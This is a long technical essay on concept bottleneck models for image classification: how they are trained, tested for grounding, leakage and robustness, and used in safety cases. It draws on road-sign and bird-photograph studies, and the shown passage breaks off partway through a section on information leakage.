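# Concept-decomposed model architectures and what they offer for verification

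## Models that decide through named concepts

A concept-decomposed model is a neural network that reaches its decision in two steps. Detectors first score a fixed set of properties with human-readable names, such as "triangular" or "bone spur present". A second, usually much simpler part then decides from those scores alone. The best-known version is the concept bottleneck model, which its developers meant for doctors and other experts to question and correct. Safety engineers have since taken an interest too, because a model made of named parts might be testable part by part, which an ordinary neural network is not.

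An ordinary neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers. The first layer multiplies and adds the input numbers (for an image, the pixel values) according to its weights and passes the results to the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces an answer. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the answers are close to the labels. Because training evaluates only the final answer, the numbers in the middle layers need not represent anything a person could name, and a tester who wants to check a middle step has no description of what it should do.

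Inspecting a finished network rarely turns up a unit that stands for a single named concept. Individual neurons, the units in a layer, often respond to many unrelated concepts. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic examine this puzzle in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their series of online papers on the inner workings of networks. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) give the usual explanation, which is superposition. A network encodes more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons.

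### The bottleneck on one road sign

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the design as

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The concept detector g turns the input x into k scores, one per concept, and the final predictor f turns those scores into the decision ŷ. The input affects the decision only through the scores, so two photographs with identical scores get identical decisions, however different they look.

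*Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) describes a German roadworks sign by four concepts: white main colour, red border, triangular shape and construction-site symbol. The full model has 43 concepts for a benchmark with 43 classes of sign. If g returned 0.98 for white, 0.95 for red border, 0.97 for triangular, 0.91 for the symbol and values near zero for everything else, f would need only one rule: if these four concepts are present and no others, answer "roadworks". If the symbol had scored 0.30, the other three concepts would have described a yield sign, which is also white and triangular with a red border. The paper shows a test image on which the model made this mistake.

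Both g and f can be built in several ways. Koh and colleagues use one network to produce all k scores. In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues (2024) train a separate network for each concept, so an engineer can replace the "triangular" module without changing the other 42. They also give a full table of the concepts each sign has. f can be a fixed rule that needs no training when such a table is clear-cut, but they recommend a trained classifier when the relation between concepts and classes is messier.

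The designer must also choose whether f receives soft or hard scores. Soft scores are the detector's numbers. Hard scores are yes-or-no values, which the model produces by applying a threshold to each number. The road-sign model of Costa de Araujo and colleagues uses a threshold of 0.5, so 0.91 and 0.51 both become "yes", while 0.49 and 0.02 both become "no". Hard scores therefore discard the detector's uncertainty, which soft scores preserve. But with k concepts, hard scores limit f to 2^k possible inputs. Four concepts give 16 inputs, and a person can check every one. Forty-three concepts give about 8.8 trillion, though at most 43 of those combinations describe a sign in the benchmark.

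Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 of these models in *What's in the Bottle?* and found that the great majority use soft scores. A few models give each concept a full probability distribution over its possible values. Knab and colleagues also point out that a zero, in either hard or soft scores, can mean that the evidence for a concept is weak, that the concept is definitely absent, or that the input doesn't show whether it is present. Most models have no way to distinguish these cases.

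### Training the two parts

The original method requires training data in triples of an input xᵢ, its true concepts cᵢ, and its true label yᵢ. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using these triples. In the table, L_C is a loss function measuring how far a predicted concept is from the true one, L_Y does the same for the label, and the sums run over examples i and concepts j.

| Scheme | What the detector g minimises | What the final predictor f minimises |
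|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) | Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ) |
| Sequential | the same sum, before f's training starts | Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ), with g frozen |
| Joint | Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ] | the same sum, at the same time |

Independent training fits f to true concept labels only, so f doesn't receive the mistakes of the detector g as input until the model is in use. Sequential training fits f to the scores that g produces. If g tends to score construction symbols too low, f can compensate by treating a middling score as a yes. In joint training, errors in the final label also change g, so the concept scores can shift away from the concept labels wherever that helps the final answer.

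The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes such a shift. The result approaches an ordinary network as λ goes to zero, because the concept labels stop mattering, and training approaches the sequential scheme as λ grows without limit. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for one of their two tasks and λ = 0.01 for the other, so "jointly trained" covers models that differ greatly in how strongly training held them to their concepts.

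### Correcting a score by hand

In an intervention, a person replaces a concept score and recomputes the decision without retraining the model. If the construction symbol on our sign has scored 0.30 but is plainly visible, the person sets the score to 1 and runs f again, and the answer changes from "yield" to "roadworks".

Koh and colleagues simulated correcting a model's concept values on knee x-rays. The model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Supplying the true values of two of the ten concepts cut the typical error (the root mean square) from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

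In that task, the true value can directly replace the predicted one. Substitution is harder with classifiers because f often receives logits, unbounded scores that another function converts to values between 0 and 1, and there is no obvious logit for "true". Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept is present and to the 5th if it is absent, which they admit is ad hoc. Giving f probabilities instead made interventions work better, but raised the error rate before any intervention from 0.199 to 0.224 on their second task, identifying bird species in photographs.

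How much a correction helps also depends on how the model was trained. On the x-rays, the independently trained model did best once all ten true concepts were in place, which makes sense, since its f was trained on true concepts. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the others. Putting true concept values into a jointly trained model with λ at 0.01 made its grades slightly worse, because its scores had drifted so far from the concepts that the true values were the wrong inputs for its f.

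An intervention changes the model's score for a concept but does not show what the concept causes in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee swelling, which predicts arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score can still improve the predicted arthritis grade.

Interventions also require a tight bottleneck, meaning that the label is computed only from the named concepts. Some networks predict concepts alongside the label, as an extra training task, so editing those predictions does not change the label. Others pass both the concepts and the raw input to the final stage, which creates a side channel, a path to the output that avoids the named concepts. The side channel can carry the same concept a second time, so correcting one score may not correct the concept everywhere.

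### Origins

The idea predates modern deep learning. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) wanted to recognise kinds of object for which they had no training images. Their method, attribute-based classification, learns to detect attributes such as shape and colour from other data, then uses a human-written description of a new class in terms of those attributes to recognise it. For animals, they used an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each species. Kumar and colleagues did something similar for faces in the same year. Networks trained to predict labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate than these systems, and the attribute-based approach remained in use mainly where training examples were scarce.

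Koh and colleagues revived this approach in 2020 and named it the concept bottleneck model. Their method converts almost any network into one by resizing a layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a training loss that ties each neuron to its concept. They tested it on 36,369 knee x-rays and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, and came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks.

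Concept labels were the main expense in building these models. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) credits models trained to match images with text, above all CLIP, with removing the need for them. A developer can describe a concept in words and use CLIP to score how well an image fits it. The literature then grew quickly, with Knab and colleagues counting two papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025 among those they survey. More than 80 per cent of the whole set deals with images only. They also distinguish choosing and defining the concepts from connecting each concept to patterns in the data, which they call grounding. Earlier work had not separated these two decisions.

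### Probes, autoencoders, experts and pipelines

Several other techniques also involve concepts or parts and are easy to confuse with a bottleneck. A concept probe, for example, starts from a trained network. To probe for stripes, a researcher collects inputs with and without them, records a middle layer's activity on both sets, and fits a small classifier to tell the sets apart. If the classifier is linear, researchers call the direction perpendicular to its boundary the concept activation vector for "stripes". In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) attach such classifiers to a network with fixed weights, then search for small changes to an image that break a rule like "red and octagonal implies stop sign".

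*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) explains that the weakness of probes is that they can pick up a mere correlation, which the network may not use. In a bottleneck, by contrast, f receives only the concept scores. Koh and colleagues also found probes less accurate at reading the concepts. On the bird photographs, probes got 9 per cent of concepts wrong, against 3 per cent for the bottleneck.

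Sparse autoencoders are also applied after a model is trained, but they don't start from a list of concepts. The autoencoder converts a layer's activity into a longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given input, and can reconstruct the original activity from that list. Each number ideally stands for one feature. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs that make a feature most active and proposes a name for it. In the original bottleneck method, by contrast, the designer chooses the names before training.

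A mixture of experts, a common architecture for large language models, is built from separate parts. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends every token (a word or piece of a word) to a few sub-networks, typically out of 8 to 128. These "experts" have no assigned subjects, and Lasy and colleagues present evidence that they do not acquire coherent ones. For each expert in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They also sorted all features by meaning into about 50 clusters. The 20 features of an expert with one coherent subject should fall in a single cluster, while a random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. On average, an expert's features spanned 11.3 clusters.

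*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) is more optimistic. It labels individual experts by the job they seem to do, such as joining word fragments or enforcing formatting, but it applies these labels, like a probe's, only after training. Even when roles are assigned in advance, experts with different roles can end up with heavily overlapping contents, according to *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026).

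A concept bottleneck model has the same kind of interfaces as a conventional pipeline, but its parts are learned in training. In a conventional pipeline, one program might find the outline of a sign, another count its corners and a third look up the result. Programmers write each part to a specification and can read the code when it fails. Koh and colleagues draw the same distinction between concept bottleneck models and feature engineering, where handwritten functions compute the intermediate quantities. Such functions can be hard to write even for a concept that is easy to name, such as "triangular".

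### What counts as verification

Verification means establishing that a model meets a stated requirement. People use the word for three rather different achievements.

The most common check is the sampled test. The tester runs the model on labelled inputs that were not used in training and counts the errors. A requirement takes the form "recall on roadworks signs is at least θ", where recall is the share of actual roadworks signs that the model finds. The result is statistical and applies to inputs like those in the sample.

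A formal proof covers every input in a defined region, including those nobody has tried. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard task. The tool receives a network, a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output, which together state a property such as "if no pixel differs from this photograph by more than ε, the answer stays the same". Within a time limit, it must prove the property or produce a counterexample. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150.

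Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. One difficulty is that many proof methods assume exact real numbers while the network computes with rounded ones, so rounding can change the result in cases very near a boundary. Another is that the precondition for an image model must be a condition on pixel values, and "the image contains a triangular sign" does not translate into one.

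A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting, with evidence behind each step. The practice dates from the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) organises a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Test results and proofs both serve as evidence, and the arguments explain why they support the claim. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out a procedure for building safety cases around learned components. Model verification is the fifth of its six stages, after requirements, data and training. A safety case can therefore fail even when every test in it has passed, if the requirement was wrong or the data did not match the conditions in which the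 system is used.

### The case for decomposition in six premises

Heidemann et al. and Costa de Araujo et al. both argue that named concepts make a learned component easier to assure. The argument depends on six premises.

1. Engineers can specify each concept and test its detector alone. Costa de Araujo and colleagues write requirements of this kind for the roadworks sign: among images of such signs, the model must report "triangular" in at least a set share of cases, and likewise "white", "red border" and the construction symbol.

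2. The scores carry their concepts and nothing else. The failure here is leakage, information in a score about the label, or about other concepts, beyond what the true concept carries. Suppose the "triangular" score came out at 0.93 on every roadworks sign and 0.97 on every yield sign. Both signs are equally triangular, yet f could tell them apart from that score alone.

3. The learned concepts are the intended ones. This is a matter of grounding, the match between what makes a detector respond and the concept it is named for. A detector for the construction symbol might respond to the orange barriers that usually stand nearby. Where training checks only the final answers, a reasoning shortcut can arise, a wrong assignment of meanings to concepts that still gets those answers right. If every triangular sign in the data had a red border and no other sign did, the two detectors could trade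 meanings without a single wrong label.

4. The concepts suffice for the task at a tolerable cost. A concept set is complete if, once the concepts are known, the input adds nothing about the label; in symbols, y ⊥ x | c. The cost includes the labour of defining and labelling concepts, and whatever accuracy the model gives up by deciding through them.

5. Tests of the parts yield a claim about the whole. The model for this step is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which one proves a property of a system by proving a property of each part under stated assumptions about the rest. For the road sign, f must answer correctly on the assumption that its scores are correct, and g must deliver correct scores on the assumption that the images come from the intended conditions.

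6. Faults of design become findable. When the model gives a wrong answer, Knab and colleagues note, an engineer can check whether a detector misreported a concept or the predictor drew the wrong conclusion from correct ones. The same inspection can reach the design itself: if two different signs have the same list of concepts, no amount of further training will let f separate them, and the list needs another entry.

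## Testing one concept on its own

The first premise is that engineers can specify each concept and test its detector alone. Such a test needs a written specification of the concept, a set of labelled examples, and a passing threshold for the detector. The specification is harder to write than it looks, because it has to settle borderline cases, such as whether "triangular" applies to a sign with one corner under snow. Two people who label a photograph of that sign differently are testing for different concepts, and the detector's result will depend on whose labels the engineer uses.

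When a detector makes no mistakes, the strength of the resulting claim is easy to work out. Suppose its true error rate is p. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who wants 95 per cent confidence looks for the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 clean tests. A single error among the 300 raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

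The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and match the conditions in which the detector will work. Thirty frames of one sign, filmed from an approaching car, are closer to one test than to thirty, and 300 daylight photographs give no bound on the error rate at night. The confidence level also applies to only one detector at a time. A detector that errs on 1 per cent of images has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting 300 in a row right. If a model had 43 such detectors, about two would pass by luck.

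### A safety argument for roadworks signs

Costa de Araujo and colleagues give a full worked example. Their road-sign model is meant for a driver-assistance system that hands control back to the driver when the car reaches a construction zone, so the dangerous error is missing a roadworks sign. They sort the 43 concepts into five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. A roadworks sign has one concept from every group except number.

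The top-level requirement is "Roadwork signs shall be detected." For an ordinary network, this becomes a minimum recall and a minimum precision for the class, where precision is the share of the model's "roadworks" answers that are correct. With the bottleneck, the requirements can also include a minimum recall for each of the sign's four concepts.

These are templates more than tests, because each contains a threshold θ between 0 and 1 that the paper never sets. Recall is also too weak on its own, because a detector that labelled every image "triangular" would have perfect recall on roadworks signs. Costa de Araujo and colleagues say that the class-level requirements, including precision, can be extended to concepts, and a usable component test would need that extension.

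They trained the model 50 times from different random starting values, and did the same with an ordinary network built like the detector. Mean accuracy was 97.34 per cent for the bottleneck and 99.06 per cent for the ordinary network. The gap between the best runs was smaller, at 98.15 and 99.55 per cent. For roadworks signs alone, the average gap in recall was about two percentage points. The best bottleneck model missed one roadworks sign, the one it mistook for a yield sign.

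They also counted for how many of the 12,630 test images the label and all 43 concepts were correct.

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Label wrong | 0 | 285 |

Costa de Araujo and colleagues conclude from the zero that the model classifies correctly whenever its concepts are correct, but the model's design comes close to guaranteeing this result. The model uses hard scores, and every class of sign has its own pattern of concepts. All correctly read roadworks signs therefore reach the final predictor f as the same 43 yes-or-no values, and f must give them all the same answer. A wrong answer from correct concepts would mean that f had got the pattern for an entire class wrong, after seeing it many times in training. So the zero confirms that f learned a table with 43 rows. That is useful to know, but one correctly read image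 from each class would have shown it as well as the 12,288 images did.

We learn more about the detector from the 57 images in the opposite corner, where the concept list was wrong but f still gave the right label. One shows a sign ending an 80 km/h limit against a dark background, and the detector reported a red border that isn't there. Costa de Araujo and colleagues find such cases worrying because the explanation is wrong even though the answer is right. The cases could also count in the model's favour, since f recovered the right label for one in six of the 342 images with a faulty concept list.

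The study ends with a set of rules for a monitor to check while the car is driving. A valid concept list has exactly one main colour, exactly one shape, at most one border colour, at most three numbers and at most three symbols. These rules catch some errors. For example, the detector reported no main colour and no shape for one shadowed photograph of a priority-road sign, which breaks two of the rules.

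The rules don't catch the missed roadworks sign, because the detector overlooked only the construction symbol and the rules permit a sign without one. They also miss the worst error in the paper, where the detector got seven concepts wrong on a degraded photograph of an ice warning. It reported "blue", "round" and an arrow, which is a valid description of a keep-right sign. Rules like these can only flag a list of concepts that fits no sign. Stricter rules would not have caught the roadworks error, because the three remaining concepts are a valid description of a yield sign. A concept for the direction of the triangle would have helped, since yield signs point down and roadworks signs point up.

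The labels have a more basic problem. Costa de Araujo and colleagues assigned concepts to classes of sign, not to individual photographs, so every roadworks image has the same four concept labels. A detector could recognise the sign as a whole, output the four concepts that go with it, and pass every test described above. The researchers acknowledge that strongly correlated concepts make it hard to tell whether the model has learned each one, and that the detector remains a black box.

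### Looking in the wrong place

A detector is grounded if it responds to the concept it is named for. Early evidence on grounding came from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a score. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew these maps for the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs. Training the detectors independently, so that they were not optimised for the final answer, made no difference. These results are suggestive at best, because saliency methods have problems of their own, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing methods might not suit concept bottlenecks.

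A more reliable approach is to alter part of the image and check whether the score changes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels sufficient to determine it. For "red fruit", that would be the fruit and not the bowl. A detector respects locality if changing pixels outside the region does not change its score. They measured this in three ways.

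Raman and colleagues first measured how far changes outside a concept's region could push its score in the worst case. The test images were simple drawings with up to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shape in one position carried no information about the others, so there was no shortcut to learn, and every model reached perfect concept accuracy. Even so, changes elsewhere in the drawing could move a concept's score by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. Deeper networks did worse even when they held the number of weights constant. Stopping training early, penalizing large weights and training on altered images all failed to solve the problem without reducing accuracy.

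A camera might never produce these worst-case images, so the next measurement uses only images from the dataset. It compares images that agree on one concept but differ in others, and records the largest difference in that concept's score. The results were much better. When the training data covered half of the available concept combinations, the difference fell to 0.06 for the drawings and 0.14 for bird photographs and everyday scenes. Engineers can act on this by collecting training images in which concepts occur in many different combinations.

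The last measurement is how much a concept's score changes when part of a photograph is blacked out. Covering the body part that the concept describes should change the score a lot, and covering an unrelated part should hardly change it. On the bird photographs, the average changes were nearly the same, at 0.113 for the relevant part and 0.107 for an unrelated one. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a covered tail, and Raman and colleagues infer that it used the head or body to do so. The gap was wider on everyday scenes, where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, at 0.144 against 0.095.

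One recommendation is to use newer designs that give each concept a richer representation, such as concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. I would be careful with that advice because a concept's representation can be steady without being grounded.

On the bird photographs, a concept embedding model's scores moved by 0.035 when the relevant part was covered and by 0.034 when another part was. Its scores were steadier than the ordinary bottleneck's but depended no more on the relevant part. Among the newer designs, the only clear separation came on everyday scenes, where a probabilistic bottleneck's scores moved by 0.024 when the relevant part was covered and by 0.008 when another part was.

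Raman and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why ordinary accuracy tests miss all this. Take a concept that the detector cannot read from the image, and suppose it reads some others perfectly. Call a value of another concept a telltale if it settles the unread concept with probability at least 1 − α, and suppose each telltale is present in at least a share β of images. With s telltales, some detector can predict the unread concept from the others alone with an error of at most

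α + (1 − β)ˢ.

The first term is the chance that a telltale misleads, and the second is the chance that an image contains no telltale, assuming telltales are independent of one another. With α = 0.02, β = 0.3 and ten telltales, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.048. A detector that ignored the concept itself would then pass a test with a 95 per cent threshold. The theorem shows only that such a detector exists, not that training will find it, but the 112 correlated bird concepts provide many telltales.

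One reply is to build detectors whose evidence an engineer can inspect. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for skin and chest images. Its detector reads concepts from the internal code of an image generator, which can also turn the code back into a picture. To locate a concept, the method shifts the code towards more or less of that concept, regenerates the picture at several strengths, and marks the pixels that change consistently. A doctor can then check whether the marked area is where the abnormality should be.

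This added visibility did not reduce accuracy on the concepts. On skin images, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 63 per cent, level with the best competitor. On chest x-rays it was 39 per cent, level with an ordinary bottleneck. The evidence that the marked areas are correct is weaker, since it consists of example pictures. The skin dataset came with expert markings of where each concept appears, so Fang and colleagues could have measured how much the model's marked areas overlap with them. A component test could include that measurement, with its own pass threshold.

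### A blue jay with a yellow crown

Another way to separate a concept from those it usually appears with is to make images in which only that concept has changed. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) does this on a large scale. Every blue jay in the standard bird photographs has a blue crown, so a test on those photographs can't distinguish a detector of blue crowns from a detector of blue jays. A picture of a blue jay with a yellow crown makes it possible to tell them apart. A concept bottleneck model given such a picture returned the complete concept list for an ordinary blue jay.

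An image generator tends to make the same mistake and draw the crown blue. Bader and colleagues avoided this by generating two pictures in parallel, one of the altered blue jay and one of a bird on which a yellow crown looks natural, and linking the two in the early steps. They made 500 pictures for each pairing of species and concept. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checked the changed feature, and they kept the 50 pictures per pairing for which its confidence was highest. People then reviewed samples and discarded unreliable concepts and pairings. The final benchmark has 38,400 images covering 33 species, 32 concepts and 768 pairings.

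Only 17 of the 32 concepts are among the 112 that bottleneck models usually learn, so the results for those models are based on those 17. The table gives percentages, and its last column covers all concepts on ordinary bird photographs.

| Model | Reports the new concept | Leaves out the old concept | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent training | 40.8 | 51.6 | 96.7 |
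| Bottleneck, joint training | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.9 |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.39 | 100.0 | 79.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 81.3 |
| Human annotators | 94.0 | 96.8 | 82.5 |

The first column is more informative when read with the second. The independently trained bottleneck reported the new concept in 40.8 per cent of cases and the old, absent one in 48.4 per cent, so it was more likely to report a blue crown that was missing than a yellow one that was visible. The concept embedding model showed some grounding, reporting the new concept in 45.7 per cent of cases and the old one in only 12.8 per cent. Bader and colleagues stress that every model found the new concept less often than a coin toss would, but that comparison is a little harsh, because a model biased towards answering "no" will score below 50 per cent even if it responds to the right feature.

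The row for separate networks matters for engineers who want replaceable modules of the kind Heidemann and colleagues propose. Separate training ought to stop detectors from using one another's evidence. But a model that finds 0.39 per cent of new concepts and never reports an old one is predicting "absent" almost every time. It still reached 79.4 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs because most concepts are absent from most birds, which is a good reason not to use plain accuracy as a pass threshold.

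The labels are part of the problem. Most developers follow Koh and colleagues in giving all photographs of a species the same concepts, decided by majority vote. Bader and colleagues found that when a species was assigned a concept, the labels for its individual photographs agreed only 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 98.9 per cent for their own images. Training on species-wide labels rewards a detector for recognising the species and predicting the concepts assigned to it. But switching to photograph-level labels did not help. The independently trained bottleneck then detected the new concept in 32.8 per cent of cases.

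The rule of three applies only to images like those in the test. If deployment matches the test conditions, a detector that infers crown colour from species will be right as often as the test indicated. A safety engineer may then not need to care how it would classify the crown of a yellow-crowned blue jay, since no such bird exists.

But if all 112 scores depend on recognising the species, testing concepts one at a time loses most of its value, because every test measures the same ability. The errors will also occur together, as a consistent set that matches a different species. The ice-warning sign fits that pattern, since its seven wrong concepts together described a perfect keep-right sign, though one picture can't establish the cause. The test results would also stop applying as soon as the usual combinations of concepts changed, for instance when a road authority introduced a sign with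 a familiar symbol in a new shape.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, reach a more favourable verdict using the same bird photographs. They trained five models separately and attached each one's detector to the others' final predictors. If a detector and its predictor had learned an encoding specific to that pair, the swap would have sharply reduced accuracy. Average accuracy fell only from 70.7 to 70.2 per cent. They also computed each concept's balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on images with the concept and accuracy on images without it, so a detector that always answers "no" scores only 50 per cent. The mean was 91 per cent, and none of the 112 concepts fell below their cut-off of 60.

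These results depend on strong concept supervision. On a simple task with coloured shapes, the two researchers reduced the weight λ on the concept labels from 1 to 0.01. Task accuracy stayed near 100 per cent, but agreement with the true concepts dropped to 51.6 per cent, about what guessing would give. Testing only the final answers would not have revealed this drop.

The exchange test rules out private codes, but it can't rule out a shared shortcut. Five detectors trained on the same species-wide labels may all have learned to recognise the species, which would make them interchangeable but not grounded. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez make a similar point: if wings always appear against blue sky, a detector can learn to detect the sky instead, even from correct labels. Their findings are therefore compatible with those of Bader and colleagues.

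Disagreement between detectors could also help a monitor spot likely errors while the system is running, since measuring it requires no labels. On a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five detectors' scores for "grey legs" ranged from 0.02 to 0.99, and the model named the wrong species. Across the test set, the model was wrong more often when the detectors' disagreement carried through to the final answer.

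### When a foundation model writes the labels

Component tests need labeled examples, and many developers now get the labels from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) checked how well these labels agree with expert ones. They used the experts' list of concepts throughout, so a different choice of concepts can't explain the disagreements.

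Agreement varied widely between datasets. On the bird photographs, an object-finding model called Grounding DINO reached 97 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall. On photographs of celebrities, the best labeller, a version of the vision-language model LLaVA, reached 69 and 67 per cent. On computer-generated pictures of simple coloured objects, CLIP did best on the two measures together, with 32 and 30 per cent. The models' training surely included colours and shapes, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the pictures' artificial look caused the poor results. They left out larger labelling models because of the cost, and current ones may well do better. But the differences between datasets show that good labels on one kind of image don't guarantee good labels on another.

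A model can do well on its final task even when its concept detectors, trained on such labels, score poorly. On the artificial pictures, where the task was to say whether a red pill-shaped object was present, a bottleneck with CLIP-based labels had a task F1 of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.99 of a model trained on expert labels. Its concept score was 0.31, against 0.99 for the expert-trained model. The concept score is the area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably a detector ranks images with the concept above images without it. On the celebrity photographs, the CLIP-based model did better than the expert-trained one on the task (0.99 to 0.95) but much worse on the concepts (0.41 to 0.75). Guessing normally gives a concept score of 0.5, so 0.31 and 0.41 are hard to interpret, but both are clearly below the expert-trained models' scores.

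If the same foundation model labels both the training and the test images, the detector can pass its test by reproducing that model's mistakes. The test images therefore need labels from people who know the concept. This is manageable. By the rule of three, each concept needs 300 images, so 43 concepts need at most 12,900 labels, and fewer if one image serves several concepts.

Some recent designs do not start from a list of concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) picks its concepts from features a sparse autoencoder has found, and an automated system names them afterwards. Until a concept has a name, there is no specification to test it against. The paper leaves to future work checking whether the names are right and whether the evidence for each concept is correct, for which it points to Fang and colleagues as an example to follow.

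### Small changes and meaningful ones

A detector may be well grounded on ordinary photographs and still fail when they are changed slightly. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, studied changes too small for a person to notice, chosen to alter the concept scores without changing the final answer. On a knee x-ray, for example, the bone-spur score could jump while the arthritis grade stayed the same. A doctor who relied on the concepts might treat a problem the patient didn't have.

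Jointly trained models were the most vulnerable. On the bird photographs, Sinha and colleagues could remove 66 per cent of the concepts they targeted in these models, compared with 56 per cent in sequentially trained ones. The figures for knee x-rays were 62 and 54 per cent. Training models on altered images as well as ordinary ones cut the success rate to 23 per cent for birds and 1 per cent for x-rays. Neither testing on unaltered images nor watching the final answers would have revealed the weakness.

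Earlier studies disagreed about whether a bottleneck makes the final answer more stable. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that those studies were measuring different things. The team compared an ordinary network with a bottleneck built on the same pretrained network, using an image generator that could make slight, continuous changes to a picture and switch named concepts on or off.

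On pictures of birds, the bottleneck changed its answer more often than the ordinary network at every strength Zhang and colleagues tried, but only the difference with five concepts switched was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On a task with ten classes of everyday objects and animals, both models were almost perfectly stable. The number of concepts had no consistent effect. With the largest number of switches, the bottleneck changed slightly fewer answers than the ordinary network when it had 27 concepts (9.29 against 9.42 per cent) and slightly more when it had 36 (3.11 against 2.65). When the researchers searched for the most damaging changes, the bottleneck was more robust than the ordinary network to continuous variations and less robust to switched concepts. All the pictures came from a generator. Every bottleneck was added to a finished network,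 so models trained as bottlenecks from the start may behave differently.

The result for switched concepts may not be a fault either, since a human expert might well name a different species if five features of a bird changed. A component test therefore has to specify which changes should affect a score and which should not. Camera noise should not affect the score for the construction symbol, but a sticker covering the symbol should.

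## Concept scores that carry more than their concept

The second premise is that each score carries information only about its concept. A concept test can't confirm this, because it only compares each score with a yes-or-no label. Most models pass soft scores to the final predictor f, and a detector can leak a lot of extra information through the decimals of these scores while still classifying its concept correctly every time.

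### Four signs and one concept

Suppose a model has to tell apart four equally common signs (keep-right, stop, yield and roadworks) using one concept, "triangular". Yield and roadworks signs are triangular and the other two are not. Knowing only whether a sign is triangular narrows the answer to two signs, so a guess will be right 50 per cent of the time.

Suppose the detector gives every keep-right sign a score of 0.1, every stop sign 0.4, every yield sign 0.6 and every roadworks sign 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, it never gets the concept wrong. The area under the ROC curve, which needs no threshold, is also perfect, because every triangular sign scores higher than every non-triangular one. But f can identify each sign from its score, so label accuracy is 100 per cent. If the designer converts the scores to yes or no before passing them on, accuracy falls back to 50 per cent.

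Mutual information measures the difference. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y in bits, and four equally likely signs have an entropy of 2 bits. The mutual information between some quantity a and the label is the amount by which learning a reduces that uncertainty:

I(a; y) = H(y) − H(y | a).

Knowing the true concept c leaves two equally likely signs, which is 1 bit of uncertainty about the label y, so I(c; y) = 1. Knowing the score ĉ leaves no uncertainty, so I(ĉ; y) is the label's full 2 bits. The score therefore carries one more bit about the label than its concept does.

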